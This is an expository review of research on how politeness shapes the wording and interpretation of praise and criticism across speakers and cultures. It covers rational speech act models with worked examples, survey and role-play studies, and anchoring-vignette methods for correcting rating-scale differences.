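The traditional explanation for the asymmetry is politeness. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out the best-known theory in the 1970s and 1980s. They built it on *face*, the public self-image that each person wants to maintain. People want others to approve of them, and they also want others not to impose on them. Criticism threatens the first of these wants and a request threatens the second. According to Brown and Levinson, speakers judge how serious a threat is by adding three things:

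weight of the threat = listener's power over the speaker + social distance between them + size of the imposition

It is riskier for an intern to tell the head of a department "Your publication list is not rich" than for the head to say it to the intern. It is also riskier to say it to a stranger at a conference than to an office mate. (Both examples come from Gotzner and Mazzarella.) As the risk rises, speakers become more careful. They may state the criticism openly but soften it, use understatement and leave the listener to infer the criticism, or keep quiet.

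Listeners have a reason to treat "not good" and "not bad" differently. A speaker who thinks a talk was bad has a motive to avoid the word "bad", so "it wasn't good" may well be a disguised "it was bad". But a speaker who thinks the talk was good usually has no motive to avoid "good", so if they say "it wasn't bad", the most likely explanation is that "good" would have been too strong. Brown and Levinson accept that a speaker can also have a motive to avoid "good". Someone assessing the listener's rival may say "she's not bad" and mean that she is very good, because open praise would hurt the listener.

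The same motive affects scalar inferences, such as taking "some" to mean "not all". In experiments that Gotzner and Mazzarella describe, Bonnefon and colleagues found that people were less likely to draw this inference from "Some people hated your poem" than from "Some people loved your poem". Listeners evidently suspected that a tactful speaker might say "some" even if everybody hated the poem.

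Direct tests of the politeness explanation have given mixed results. Gotzner and Mazzarella varied power in one experiment and social distance in another, with about 60 American participants in each. If politeness produces the asymmetry, people should interpret "not fair" more strongly when an employee says it to a boss than when the boss says it to an employee, while their interpretation of "not unfair" should not change. Participants interpreted both phrases more strongly when the employee was speaking. Social distance made no overall difference.

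Mazzarella and Gotzner reversed the usual threat by making praise the unwelcome news. In one scene, you are competing for a job and an office mate looks at your rival's CV. A tactful colleague might say "not bad" rather than "good", so listeners should strengthen "not bad" more than "not good". But in two experiments with 60 and 90 participants, people still strengthened the negated favourable words more, and the second experiment found no significant difference between ordinary and reversed scenes. This suggests that something about favourable and unfavourable words themselves is responsible for the difference.

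Jeong and colleagues doubted that all the reversals had worked. In one scene, a gambling addict finds the casino closed and hears "You are not lucky", and it isn't obvious which outcome participants would consider desirable. Jeong and colleagues therefore stated what the speaker wanted, such as a slow drive for someone who gets carsick, and checked that participants had understood. In ordinary scenes, negation moved favourable words 0.66 of the way along the scale and unfavourable words 0.53. In the reversed scenes, both figures were about 0.58. The asymmetry disappeared but didn't reverse, which suggests that both politeness and the words themselves contribute.

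One theory of how wording affects the strength of praise or criticism is that people describe clear cases simply and save roundabout phrases for unusual ones. "Not bad" is doubly roundabout because it negates a negative word, so it suggests something far from a typical good case. Another theory is that people prefer favourable words even when they don't need to spare anyone's feelings. Listeners who know this would find "not good" a natural way to express a low opinion.

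Deniability may matter too. A speaker who says "Mary is not happy" can later deny calling her sad. In *On the Role of Loopholes in Polite Communication*, Gotzner and Scontras (2024) reasoned that this is easiest with subjective words, because two people can disagree about who counts as happy without either being wrong. When adjectives were negated, more subjective favourable ones did tend to receive stronger readings (a correlation of 0.54), but subjectivity made no difference for unfavourable ones. The correlation is based on 20 pairs of adjectives, so its size is uncertain.

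### Is politeness the same everywhere?

Brown and Levinson claimed that face and the reasoning speakers use to protect it are universal, although cultures differ in how much weight they give to power, distance and different impositions. Critics object that the theory generalises a Western concern with individual autonomy. Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in 1988 that Japanese speakers care more about acknowledging their place in relation to others than about protecting their freedom of action. Yueguo Gu made a related point about Chinese in 1990. A host who keeps pressing a guest to stay for dinner is being polite, although the insistence would count as an imposition under the theory.

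Sachiko Ide raised a different objection, that much politeness isn't strategic. A Japanese speaker has to choose a more or less formal verb even to remark that today is Saturday, which threatens nobody. The choice follows from social convention and the relationship between the speakers, so a theory in which people calculate threats and then soften them explains little about it.

These objections allow for both strategy and convention. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* models a polite choice as a weighted mixture of what benefits the speaker and what the community expects. Listeners can learn more about a speaker's opinion from a softened phrase chosen for the occasion than from one that everyone in the community uses by default.

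### Working backwards from "it wasn't terrible"

The *rational speech act* model turns this kind of reasoning into arithmetic. It treats a speaker as choosing words for their effect on a listener, and a listener as working backwards from those words to the speaker's opinion. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, applied it to tact. Their running example is Bob, who has recited a poem and asks Ann how it was. In the simpler version of the model, each thing Ann could say has a utility:

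utility = φ × ln(P) + (1 − φ) × V − C

- P is the probability that a listener who takes the words literally would assign to Ann's true opinion. Its logarithm, ln(P), is 0 if the words leave no doubt and falls steeply if they mislead.
- V is how good such a listener would think the poem was, on average, and so how pleased Bob would be.
- C is the cost of the words, which is higher for longer phrases.
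- φ is the weight that Ann gives to being informative, from 0 (she cares only about being kind) to 1 (only about being accurate).

Ann usually picks the phrase with the highest utility. The chance that she picks a given phrase is proportional to e^(α × utility), so a larger α makes her pick the highest-utility phrase more often.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann's opinion can be terrible (worth 0), poor (1) or good (2), and that Bob considers all three equally likely beforehand. Ann cares equally about accuracy and kindness, so φ is 0.5. We set α to 3 and give "it wasn't terrible" a penalty of 0.1, with no penalty for the shorter phrases. The second column of the table gives each phrase's literal meaning, as the probabilities that a literal listener would assign to the three opinions. The other columns give the chance that Ann uses the phrase for each opinion she might hold.

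| Phrase | Literal meaning: terrible / poor / good | If she thinks it terrible | If she thinks it poor | If she thinks it good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 90% / 8% / 2% | 64% | 1% | 0% |
| "It was bad" | 30% / 65% / 5% | 32% | 37% | 0% |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 2% / 49% / 49% | 1% | 53% | 14% |
| "It was good" | 2% / 8% / 90% | 3% | 9% | 86% |

If Ann thinks the poem is poor, her two best options are these:

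- "It was bad": 0.5 × ln(0.65) + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.16
- "It wasn't terrible": 0.5 × ln(0.49) + 0.5 × 1.47 − 0.1 = 0.28

"It was bad" is more accurate, but the extra kindness of "it wasn't terrible" outweighs its lower accuracy and greater length. If she thinks the poem is good, "it was good" scores 0.89 because it is kinder, clearer and shorter than "it wasn't terrible", which scores 0.28.

When Bob hears "it wasn't terrible", he compares how likely Ann would be to say it if she held each opinion. The chance that she thinks the poem is poor is 0.53 / (0.01 + 0.53 + 0.14), or about 78%, and the chance that she thinks it is good is about 20%. If he took the phrase literally, he would consider the two opinions equally likely.

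Most of that shift doesn't depend on tact. If Bob believed that Ann cared only about accuracy, he would still put the chance that she had a poor opinion at 69%, because she could have said "it was good" and didn't. Her kindness raises the figure to 78% because it gives her a reason to avoid saying "it was bad". In the full model, Bob doesn't know how much Ann cares about kindness, so he has to infer that from her words too.

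### What people chose to say about the poem

Yoon and colleagues tested their model on 202 people in the United States. Each read 12 scenes like the one with Ann and Bob. In each scene, zero to three hearts showed the speaker's true opinion, and the speaker's goal was to be informative, kind or both. Participants then chose what the speaker would most likely say from two menus, one with "It was" and "It wasn't" and the other with "terrible", "bad", "good" and "amazing". A separate group of 51 people had judged the literal meanings of the eight possible phrases.

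Participants chose more negated phrases for a speaker who wanted to be both kind and informative about a bad performance than for a speaker with only one of those goals. For the speaker with both goals, they strongly preferred "it wasn't terrible" and "it wasn't bad" even when the poem deserved a rating of no hearts. Taken literally, both phrases rule out the speaker's actual opinion.

The simpler formula didn't fully explain this preference, so Yoon and colleagues added a third goal, self-presentation. A speaker who can't be both truthful and kind about an awful poem can at least let the listener see that they care about both. The full model gives each goal its own weight:

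utility = weight₁ × informativeness + weight₂ × kindness + weight₃ × self-presentation − cost

These were the weights that best fitted participants' choices:

| Speaker's goal | Informativeness | Kindness | Self-presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Be both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

The full model explained 97% of the variance in participants' choices, compared with 92% for informativeness and kindness together and 83% for informativeness alone. A model with informativeness and self-presentation but no kindness reached 96%. These figures are high partly because almost nobody chose some of the phrases, which any reasonable model would predict. Yoon and colleagues therefore also used a measure that penalises flexible models, and found that the data favoured the full model over the next-best model by a factor of at least 50,000.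 The full model was also the only one that reproduced the strong preference for negated phrases about the worst poems.

The experiment supports the model's account of how people expect a tactful speaker to behave. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conversation, where people don't announce their goals and can comment on one part of a poem instead of judging the whole. Self-presentation can also make criticism harsher. In the model, a speaker who wants to look honest uses harsher words than one who is simply honest, and Yoon and colleagues speculate that this could make a group overly critical.

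### The same opinion in different words

Anyone who reads strength off the words alone will misjudge some speakers more than others. Suppose Carol shares all of Ann's opinions about poems but cares only about accuracy. With the same invented numbers, Carol calls a poor poem "bad" about 76% of the time, and Ann does so 37% of the time. An analyst who takes every phrase literally, and gives it the average value in the worked example, would score their remarks like this:

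| Shared opinion of the poem | Carol's average score | Ann's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Terrible (0) | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Poor (1) | 0.92 | 1.23 |
| Good (2) | 1.84 | 1.82 |

Ann looks like a rater with a smaller slope, although she sees just as much difference between the poems as Carol does. Subtracting a fixed amount from her scores would correct her remarks about bad poems but make her praise look too faint. To do better, the analyst would need to know how much Ann cares about kindness, which they can't learn from a single remark.

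High praise can be hard to interpret. Yoon and colleagues point out that if Ann calls a poem "amazing", she may think it is superb or may just be trying to be nice, whereas "terrible" leaves little doubt about her opinion because kindness can't explain it. Blunt criticism from a polite speaker is therefore better evidence of their opinion than lavish praise.

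## Do cultures and individuals word the same judgement at different strengths?

Cultures differ in how strongly people word praise and criticism, but the differences are smaller and less stable than national stereotypes suggest. Britons and Americans interpret a few common words differently. In role-plays, Germans criticise more directly than native English speakers. The way students in one Chinese city answer compliments changed within a generation. People from the same country also vary a great deal.

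Most studies look at either what people say or how they interpret others. People don't always interpret others by the standard they use for their own speech. A Briton who rarely says "fantastic", for example, may still know exactly what an American means by it.

### "Quite" and "very" in Britain and America

Ann sounds milder than Carol because she cares more about being kind. If whole countries differed like this, politeness would explain why their people word the same opinion differently. The words themselves might also mean different things in different places. Machino and colleagues tested both explanations in three small experiments on how British and American participants interpret modifiers.

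The first experiment combined five modifiers with four unfavourable descriptions ("exhausted", "boring", "difficult" and "concerned") and three favourable ones ("understandable", "impressive" and "helpful"). Each of the 23 UK and 26 US participants rated 35 sentences with a modifier and 35 without. The researchers expressed every rating in standard deviations from that person's own average, to remove differences in how individuals use the scale. They then subtracted the rating of the plain sentence from the rating of the modified one.

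On this measure, "quite" added 0.28 of a standard deviation less for British participants than for Americans, and "very" added 0.28 more. For someone whose ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, each difference would be 7 points. The two groups did not reliably differ on "slightly", "kind of" or "extremely".

Britons and Americans differed reliably over "quite" only when it came before an unfavourable word. Britons took "quite boring" as a milder complaint than Americans did, but the groups did not reliably differ over "quite helpful". The difference over "very" was clearest with favourable words, though even there it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

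These are modest results from a small sample. The p-values for "quite" and "very" were 0.023 and 0.032, and neither meets the threshold of 0.01 that a strict correction for testing five modifiers would require. The evidence that the countries differ on the five modifiers taken together is stronger (p = 0.006).

In the second experiment, a narrator described the scene, so nobody had a listener to please. Participants read that Lisa's tips were very helpful, instead of reading Amy tell Lisa "You've been very helpful". Among these 39 participants, the gap over "quite" remained but the gap over "very" closed. This suggests a difference in what "quite" literally means, although people may still read a narrator's remarks as if someone had said them aloud.

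In the third experiment, 40 people rated how polite each remark was. Their ratings helped predict how strongly participants in the first experiment had interpreted the modifiers. But allowing for British and American differences in perceived politeness did not significantly improve the predictions (p = 0.60).

Machino and colleagues then fitted a version of the rational speech act model, with weights on politeness and informativeness and a penalty for adding a modifier. A higher penalty makes listeners read more into a modifier, because the speaker must have had a reason to add it. The model also included a range of strengths that each modifier could literally describe.

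They compared nine versions, which differed in what could vary between the two countries. AIC and BIC measure how well a model fits, with a penalty for each extra number it estimates. Lower scores are better, and BIC's penalty is usually heavier.

| What could differ between the UK and the US | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22,530 | 22,622 |
| Weight on politeness | 22,532 | 22,629 |
| Weight on informativeness | 22,520 | 22,618 |
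| Cost of a modifier | 22,529 | 22,627 |
| Informativeness and cost | 22,507 | 22,611 |
| Meaning of "quite" | 22,485 | 22,590 |
| Meaning of "very" | 22,489 | 22,593 |
| Meanings of all the wordings | 22,491 | 22,656 |
| Everything | 22,448 | 22,631 |

Letting the weight on politeness differ did not improve the fit, and removing politeness from the model made it only slightly worse. Letting informativeness and cost differ together improved both scores, and letting the meaning of a single word differ improved them more.

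Machino and colleagues conclude that British and American English differ in what words mean, in how much weight speakers give to being informative and in how strongly they avoid extra words. The version of the model in which everything differs has the best AIC, which supports that conclusion. But the version in which only "quite" differs has the best BIC, and the full version has a worse BIC than the one with no national differences. The evidence for a difference in word meanings is therefore firmer than that for the whole combination.

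The experiments do not show that Britons and Americans are equally polite. The politeness ratings may have been a poor measure of what speakers care about, and one figure per country hides differences between regions and social classes. The experiments also do not show how often people in either country say "quite" or "very".

### Do tables of British understatement get it right?

A popular joke table translates British English for foreigners. In the version Fortune (2016) published, "That's not bad" means "That's good", and "Quite good" means "A bit disappointing". The table's origin is unclear, but Language Log's *Translated phrase-list jokes* connects it with a 2004 column in *The Economist*, which attributed the joke to Dutch people doing business with the British.

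Machino and colleagues found that British and American participants differed over "quite" only when it modified unfavourable words. Their results do not support the entry for "quite good", although they did not test "good" itself.

The entry for "not bad" is also poorly supported by survey data. In October 2018, the polling company YouGov asked Britons to score words and phrases from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). "Not bad" averaged 5.13, close to "average" at 5.09 and well below "good" at 6.92. People also disagreed more about "not bad", with only 33% scoring it exactly 5, compared with 66% for "average".

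A written list of phrases leaves out tone of voice, which may determine how strong a judgement each phrase expresses. *British culture*, an online guide that reproduces the table, says that "not bad" can mean "very good" when said in the right tone.

YouGov ran the same survey in the United States. These are some of the average scores:

| Word or phrase | Britons | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Abysmal | 1.21 | 2.55 |
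| Terrible | 1.75 | 2.23 |
| Very bad | 1.76 | 2.22 |
| Mediocre | 4.29 | 4.28 |
| Average | 5.09 | 5.43 |
| Excellent | 8.95 | 8.67 |
| Outstanding | 9.11 | 8.59 |
| Perfect | 9.16 | 8.75 |

Britons gave lower scores to 28 of the 31 words that averaged below 8 in both countries, and higher scores to eight of the nine most positive words. YouGov took this as support for the stereotype that Britons are unenthusiastic, except at the very top of the scale. But the survey only measured how people score words, and someone who gives "outstanding" a 9 may rarely say it.

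The British scores are also more spread out. "Terrible" and "perfect" are 7.4 points apart for Britons and 6.5 for Americans, though the British reputation for understatement would suggest the opposite. The British may hear strong words as stronger, or they may use the ends of a numerical scale more readily.

Careless answers could produce a similar pattern. If Americans shared the British scores but one in ten answered at random, their average would be 8.74 for "perfect" and 2.08 for "terrible", close to the actual figures. But it would be only 1.59 for "abysmal", so carelessness can't explain the whole difference.

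In January 2019, YouGov tested the table itself by asking people which of its translations best matched their own understanding of each phrase. According to the BBC's *YouGov survey*, about 1,700 Britons and 1,900 Americans took part. These percentages chose the hidden meaning:

| Phrase | Hidden meaning | Britons | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With the greatest respect" | I think you are an idiot | 68% | 40% |
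| "I'll bear it in mind" | I've forgotten it already | 55% | 38% |
| "I hear what you say" | I disagree and don't want to discuss it | 48% | 32% |
| "That is a very brave proposal" | You are insane | 44% | 31% |

Britons were more likely to see a hidden criticism in all four phrases, so the table is partly right about them. But many Britons did not see one, and 45% took "I hear what you say" to mean the speaker accepts their point of view. The two countries agreed on some other phrases, and most people in both thought "I was a bit disappointed that" was a polite way to express annoyance.

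The survey probably exaggerates how harshly people interpret these phrases, because the translations were jokes. Someone who thinks "with the greatest respect" signals mild disagreement had to choose between "I think you are an idiot" and "I am listening to you". Some respondents may also have already known the table.

### Complaints in German, English and other languages

Researchers who study what people say often use role-plays or written tasks, which put everyone in the same situation. The best-known project of this kind, the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, compared requests and apologies in several languages, including German, Hebrew, Canadian French, Argentinian Spanish, and British and Australian English. It did not cover praise or criticism, but later studies of complaints borrowed its method of counting expressions that strengthen or soften a remark.

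House and Kasper (1981), in *Politeness markers in English and German*, compared the complaints German and British participants made when acting out situations, using an eight-level scale of directness. Stadler (2025), in *Conventionalization, expectation, politeness and pragmatic impact*, reproduces their examples, which concern a borrowed blouse. The least direct is "Odd, my blouse was perfectly clean last night", and the most direct is "You are really mean".

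Germans most often used the sixth level, which includes "You have ruined my blouse". British participants spread their complaints evenly over the third to sixth levels. The two groups used similar numbers of strengthening and softening expressions but favoured different kinds.

A complaint can be strong without being direct. Sauer (2000), in *Complaints*, points out that "Terrible, this stain won't ever come off" ranks as less direct than "Did you wear my blouse by any chance?" The directness scale depends mainly on how openly the speaker blames the listener, so a furious complaint about the stain can rank below a calm question about the blouse. House and Kasper's results therefore show that Germans placed blame more openly, which is only part of how strongly they disapproved.

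Sauer recorded 42 people responding aloud to the same 12 situations, such as a flatmate leaving the kitchen dirty. Fourteen were Germans speaking German, 14 were Germans speaking English as a second language, and 14 were native speakers of Canadian English.

| | Germans in German | Germans in English | Canadians in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints that did not blame the listener | 14% | 18% | 42% |
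| Complaints that criticised the listener's behaviour or character | 14% | 12% | 2% |
| Strengthening expressions per utterance | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Softening expressions per utterance | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The Germans blamed and criticised the listener more, but they also softened their remarks more. Counting only phrases such as "a bit" and "I think" would make the Germans seem the gentlest speakers. DeCapua (1989), an earlier study that Sauer describes, also found that Germans speaking German used twice as many strengthening and softening expressions as Americans speaking English.

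The Canadians may have used milder words partly because they were less annoyed, since they rated the situations as less frustrating. They also said more often that they would not complain in real life. Those who do complain would then be a more selected group, so the two countries' everyday complaints might sound more alike than they did in the role-plays.

The Germans kept most of their habits when they spoke English, even though all of them had spent at least three months in Canada. Sharing a language does not remove differences in wording, at least not quickly. Sauer notes that when a foreigner's grammar and vocabulary are good, native speakers often mistake such habits for personality flaws, because nothing suggests a language problem.

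Blunt words may give less offence where people expect them. Stadler recorded informal conversations among German speakers, mostly from Bavaria, and collected remarks she overheard. She argues that Germans value honesty over overt politeness, and that a plain German command can serve the same purpose as a polite English request. In one example, a flight attendant ordered a passenger in German to sit down, then repeated the order in English with "please". Her method shows how particular listeners reacted, but it can't measure how much Germans differ from other people.

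Findings from outside western Europe and North America do not fit a simple contrast between direct Westerners and indirect Asians. In a study by Murphy and Neu (1995), which Sauer reviews, American and Korean participants responded in English to a scenario of a student objecting to a professor about a low grade. All the Americans complained, often accepting some responsibility for the problem, while most of the Koreans criticised the professor. Other Americans tended to find the criticisms disrespectful. However, the Koreans were speaking a second language and may not have known how harsh they sounded.

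Olshtain and Weinbach asked native speakers and advanced learners of Hebrew to write what they would say in various situations. Most people in both groups chose an explicit complaint, the middle of five levels of severity, but the learners wrote more and used more softening and strengthening expressions. Ho (2010), in *The act of complaining in Brunei*, analysed real complaints, using letters written in English to the *Borneo Bulletin* between 1988 and 2005. Ho compared letters from different years, so the study can show whether complaints changed within Brunei, but not whether Bruneians complain more mildly than people elsewhere.

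Written tasks may also miss some of the softening people use in speech. Beebe and Cummings compared written refusals with refusals over the telephone and found less hedging, repetition and explanation in the written ones. If speakers in one culture soften their criticism mainly in these ways, a written task will make them look blunter than they are.

### Replies to compliments in Chinese

Accounts of Chinese politeness often hold that a modest speaker should reject praise, so replying "I did terribly" to a compliment may be weak evidence of what the speaker thinks of their own work. Chen, who studied replies to compliments in Xi'an in 1993, explained that a speaker has to appear humble but does not have to feel humble.

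*Evaluations of Chinese compliment responses* (Jia, 2026) reviews almost three decades of these studies. In Chen's 1993 written task, people in Xi'an accepted 1% of compliments and rejected 96%, while Americans accepted 39%. When Chen and Yang repeated the study in Xi'an in 2010 with younger students, they found that 63% of compliments were accepted and 9% rejected. Part of the fall in rejections comes from a change in method, since the first study counted explanations as rejections. Excluding explanations lowers the 1993 rejection rate to 77%, which is still far above the 2010 rate.

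People also reply to compliments differently depending on who is present. Xia and colleagues found that people in Beijing accepted 44% of compliments when only two people were present, but 18% when a third person could hear. Among Chinese speakers in Singapore, a study of natural conversation found that 53% of replies to compliments were rejections. These differences within one language are as large as many differences between languages.

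In *Reconsidering Chinese modesty*, Spencer-Oatey and Ng (2002) asked 168 students in Guilin and Shanghai and 158 in Hong Kong to rate replies to compliments on achievements such as coming top in an exam. Both groups rated "thank you" as appropriate, averaging 4.15 on the mainland and 4.05 in Hong Kong on a five-point scale.

Hong Kong students rated rejections of compliments as more appropriate than the mainland group did. A set phrase meaning "you're flattering me" averaged 3.98 in Hong Kong and 3.09 on the mainland, and a plain denial, such as "No, I did badly", averaged 2.97 and 2.17. Region explained between 27% and 29% of the variance in ratings of rejections, and almost none for acceptances. The researchers had expected Hong Kong students to be less favourable towards rejections because of the influence of English.

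Jia's own experiment shows that people can interpret the same reply differently. In it, 512 students of English at Chinese universities read about a student called Xiaohong who receives a compliment. In one scene, someone praises her speech, and she either accepts the praise, says the speech was "just okay" or says she did terribly. When Xiaohong rejected a compliment outright, 93% of the students attributed her reply to modesty. When she only played it down, 57% did, and more students thought she lacked confidence or really believed she had done poorly.

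These students probably know more about English-speaking customs than most people in China do. Even so, Jia's result suggests that a stronger phrase isn't necessarily better evidence of a stronger opinion, because an outright rejection can be so conventional that listeners ignore its literal meaning.

### Star ratings in different languages

Online reviews provide much more data than role-plays, but customers in different countries often buy different things. In *User Reviews and Language*, Hale (2016) reduced this problem by comparing the star ratings that reviewers writing in different languages gave the same London attractions on TripAdvisor. The correlations between languages were generally high, though higher for some pairs than others, so speakers of different languages largely agreed about which attractions were better.

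Reviewers in two languages can use the stars differently even when their ratings are highly correlated. Suppose reviewers in one language give three museums averages of 3, 4 and 5 stars, and reviewers in another give the same museums 3, 3.5 and 4. The correlation is exactly 1, although the second group's averages differ by half as much. Adding a star to every rating in one language would not change the correlation either.

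Comparing average ratings would reveal those gaps but not explain them. Hale points out that an attraction may offer different information in different languages. If a museum has an excellent English audio guide and a poor Japanese one, Japanese visitors who give it fewer stars may be accurately expressing a lower opinion. Visitors also differ in what they paid to get there, what they expected and whether they write a review.

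Comparing reviews that give the same number of stars could show whether people in one country use milder language, but not which group's words better match its opinions, because stars are also a form of expression. A fairer test would give everyone the same experience, as the research on rating scales did with its 30 fictional people.

### Differences within a culture

People who share a language can word the same kind of message very differently. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) analysed how 30 native English speakers from the UK and the US talked by text to a cooking assistant whose replies were secretly written by a person. The researchers counted how often each participant did things such as thanking the assistant, praising it or saying "please", then used a computer to group participants with similar habits.

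The largest group, of 16 people, rarely thanked or praised the assistant and often typed only "next". Seven people regularly wrote things like "Awesome, thank you", and six asked many questions but thanked it less often. One person was so appreciative that the method put them in a group of their own. An analyst who judged satisfaction by the amount of praise would rank the first group as the least satisfied, though many of its members may have treated the assistant as a machine. With so few people, the groups are uncertain, and the method could equally have supported three instead of four.

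Listeners in one country also disagree about how polite a remark sounds. Jia describes a study by Haugh and Chang (2019) in which Australians judged the same apology. Their ratings ranged from "very impolite" to "very polite", roughly in a bell curve, and age did not explain the spread.

Evidence on particular groups is patchy, and much of it concerns requests. In their review of earlier work, Elsweiler and colleagues report that women tended to hedge and men to make direct requests when using ChatGPT, and that age affects how directly Germans ask for things. "Please" is routine in British English, but Americans often avoid it, especially when one person has power over the other. British students are deferential in emails to their lecturers, whereas Australian students write more as equals. These findings don't show that women, older people or Australians would praise or criticise the same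 thing more mildly.

In Jia's experiment, neither age nor gender made a significant difference to how students rated the replies, though all the students were between 18 and 29, which left little room for an effect of age. How they explained a reply mattered more. Those who thought Xiaohong was being modest when she played down a compliment rated her reply as more appropriate than those who didn't (3.04 compared with 2.75). Jia recorded the students' explanations rather than assigning them, so students may instead have explained a reply more kindly because they liked it.

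Status affects wording as well as interpretation. In Olshtain and Weinbach's Hebrew study, the two people's relative power and social distance influenced the length and severity of complaints. The same person may therefore sound mild when reviewing a manager's work and harsh when reviewing a trainee's. The evidence on personality is more indirect. Elsweiler and colleagues cite research linking extroversion and agreeableness to the styles people prefer in a chatbot, but people may not write in the style they like to read.

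### Learning one speaker's habits

A person's country or gender predicts so little about how they word things that a listener would do better to learn each speaker's habits. The rational speech act model offers one account of how that could work. With the invented numbers used earlier, Carol calls a poor poem "bad" 76% of the time and Ann 37% of the time. Suppose Bob meets someone new, who is equally likely to talk like Ann or like Carol. If she calls a poem "bad" and Bob already knows it is poor, the odds that she talks like Carol become 76 to 37, or about 2 to 1. After three such remarks, the odds are nearly 9 to 1, a probability of about 90%.

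This works only because Bob knows how good the poems are. If he hasn't heard them, he can't tell whether "bad" comes from a blunt speaker describing a poor poem or a kind one describing a terrible poem, even after hearing more remarks of the same sort.

People also change how they talk to suit their listener. Elsweiler and colleagues describe research on spoken conversations in which users shifted their style towards a computer assistant's. If people do the same when they praise and criticise, Bob may learn Ann's habits from her conversations with a blunt colleague and then misjudge what she says to a gentle one.

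## Can stronger feeling be told apart from stronger expression?

Researchers cannot tell stronger feeling from stronger expression using ratings alone. They must also assume something, such as that everyone sees a certain case in the same way or that everyone's feelings vary by the same amount. If the assumption is wrong, they may miss a real difference between people or find one that does not exist.

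### Two explanations for the same ratings

Suppose Nadia and Tom rate three answers to a question about insulin. Nadia gives them 9, 5 and 1 out of 10, and Tom gives them 4, 6 and 5. Nadia may have diabetes and care a great deal about which answer is used, or she may care no more than Tom does but like to use the whole scale.

The offset-and-slope model fits both explanations exactly. Suppose both people have an offset of 5 and Tom has a slope of 1. If Nadia's slope is also 1, her underlying evaluations are 4, 0 and −4. If her slope is 4, they are 1, 0 and −1.

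| Answer | Nadia's rating | Tom's rating | Average evaluation if Nadia feels more strongly | Average evaluation if Nadia only rates more strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 5 | −2 | −0.5 |

Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants the answer with the highest *average utility*, the mean of how much each person values an outcome on a scale they are assumed to share. That answer is A if Nadia feels more strongly, and B if she only gives stronger ratings.

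More ratings of the same kind would not help, because for any positive number k:

slope × evaluation = (slope ÷ k) × (k × evaluation)

In Nadia's case k is 4, and any rating she gives next will also fit both explanations. The offset has a similar problem, because a person who likes every answer a little more than others do gives the same ratings as a person with a more generous baseline.

Even the claim that Nadia cares "four times as much" assumes that the steps of the scale are equal. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* re-estimates more than 40,000 results from over 80 economics papers on wellbeing, allowing for the mildly unequal steps found in its experiments. The direction of the effects rarely changed, but their relative sizes were unreliable. It is therefore safer to conclude that Nadia prefers A to B than to say by how much.

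### Rating the same fictional case

Anchoring vignettes, like the 30 fictional people whom students rated for conscientiousness, can supply the missing information. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, show how two vignettes solve the offset-and-slope model when there is no noise:

corrected position = (own rating − rating of lower vignette) ÷ (rating of higher vignette − rating of lower vignette)

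The correction rescales each person's ratings so that their rating of the lower vignette becomes 0 and their rating of the higher one becomes 1. Suppose Ruth and Sam rate how satisfied they are with a chatbot, and then how satisfied the fictional users in two vignettes are. Priya got a muddled answer about a parking fine, and Leo got a clear and correct one. Ruth gives herself 5, Priya 3 and Leo 6. Sam gives himself 7, Priya 4 and Leo 10. Ruth's corrected position is (5 − 3) ÷ (6 − 3), or 0.67, and Sam's is (7 − 4) ÷ (10 − 4), or 0.5, so Ruth is more satisfied than Sam even though she gave herself a lower rating.

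The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first, *response consistency*, is that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. Someone who feels inferior to the people in the vignettes might violate this assumption by setting a higher bar for themselves. The second, *vignette equivalence*, is that everyone perceives the same level of what is being rated in each vignette, apart from random error.

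King and colleagues tested the method on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. They asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, then asked the same about five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water. The most powerful of the five is helping to elect an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem. The least powerful, Moses, cannot vote and "suffers in silence".

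In their raw answers, Mexicans reported having less say in government than the Chinese did, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. The order reversed when King and colleagues recorded only where people placed themselves relative to the vignettes. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in one of the vignettes.

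The corrected order is easier to believe because it matches what anyone could observe about the two political systems. Feelings can rarely be checked this way. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) report the economist Angus Deaton's objection that people differ in how much they empathize with the person in a vignette and may fill in missing details from their own lives.

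That would be a serious problem for telling feeling from expression. If Sam cares a great deal about accuracy, he may imagine that Priya was furious and Leo delighted. His own strong feelings will then push his ratings of them far apart, and the formula will remove that effect as if it came only from how he habitually uses the scale.

### Grey circles and unrelated questions

Benjamin and colleagues propose adding questions that need no empathy, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. In their study, 3,358 people recruited online answered 18 *calibration questions*, which included vignettes as well as pictures, and rated their own lives. People who gave higher numbers on the calibration questions also tended to rate their own wellbeing higher. Those who spread their calibration answers widely tended to do the same when rating their own lives.

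The method assumes that everyone sees the circles alike and uses numbers for darkness much as they do for happiness. The evidence partly supports this. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to different kinds of question, so a correction based on circles alone would miss the rest. In a rare test against a known quantity, they also had people report their height in ordinary units and rate it from 0 to 100. The two answers matched better after the correction.

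The correction barely changed how life satisfaction varied with demographic characteristics, but it changed several results for anxiety. After the researchers adjusted for both response errors and scale use, the variance in wellbeing between people fell by more than half.

The method works better for groups than for individuals. With a realistic number of calibration questions, estimates for a single person are noisy and biased, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages, variances and correlations instead. It would be hard for them to tell whether Nadia exaggerates differences, even if they could show that the sample as a whole does.

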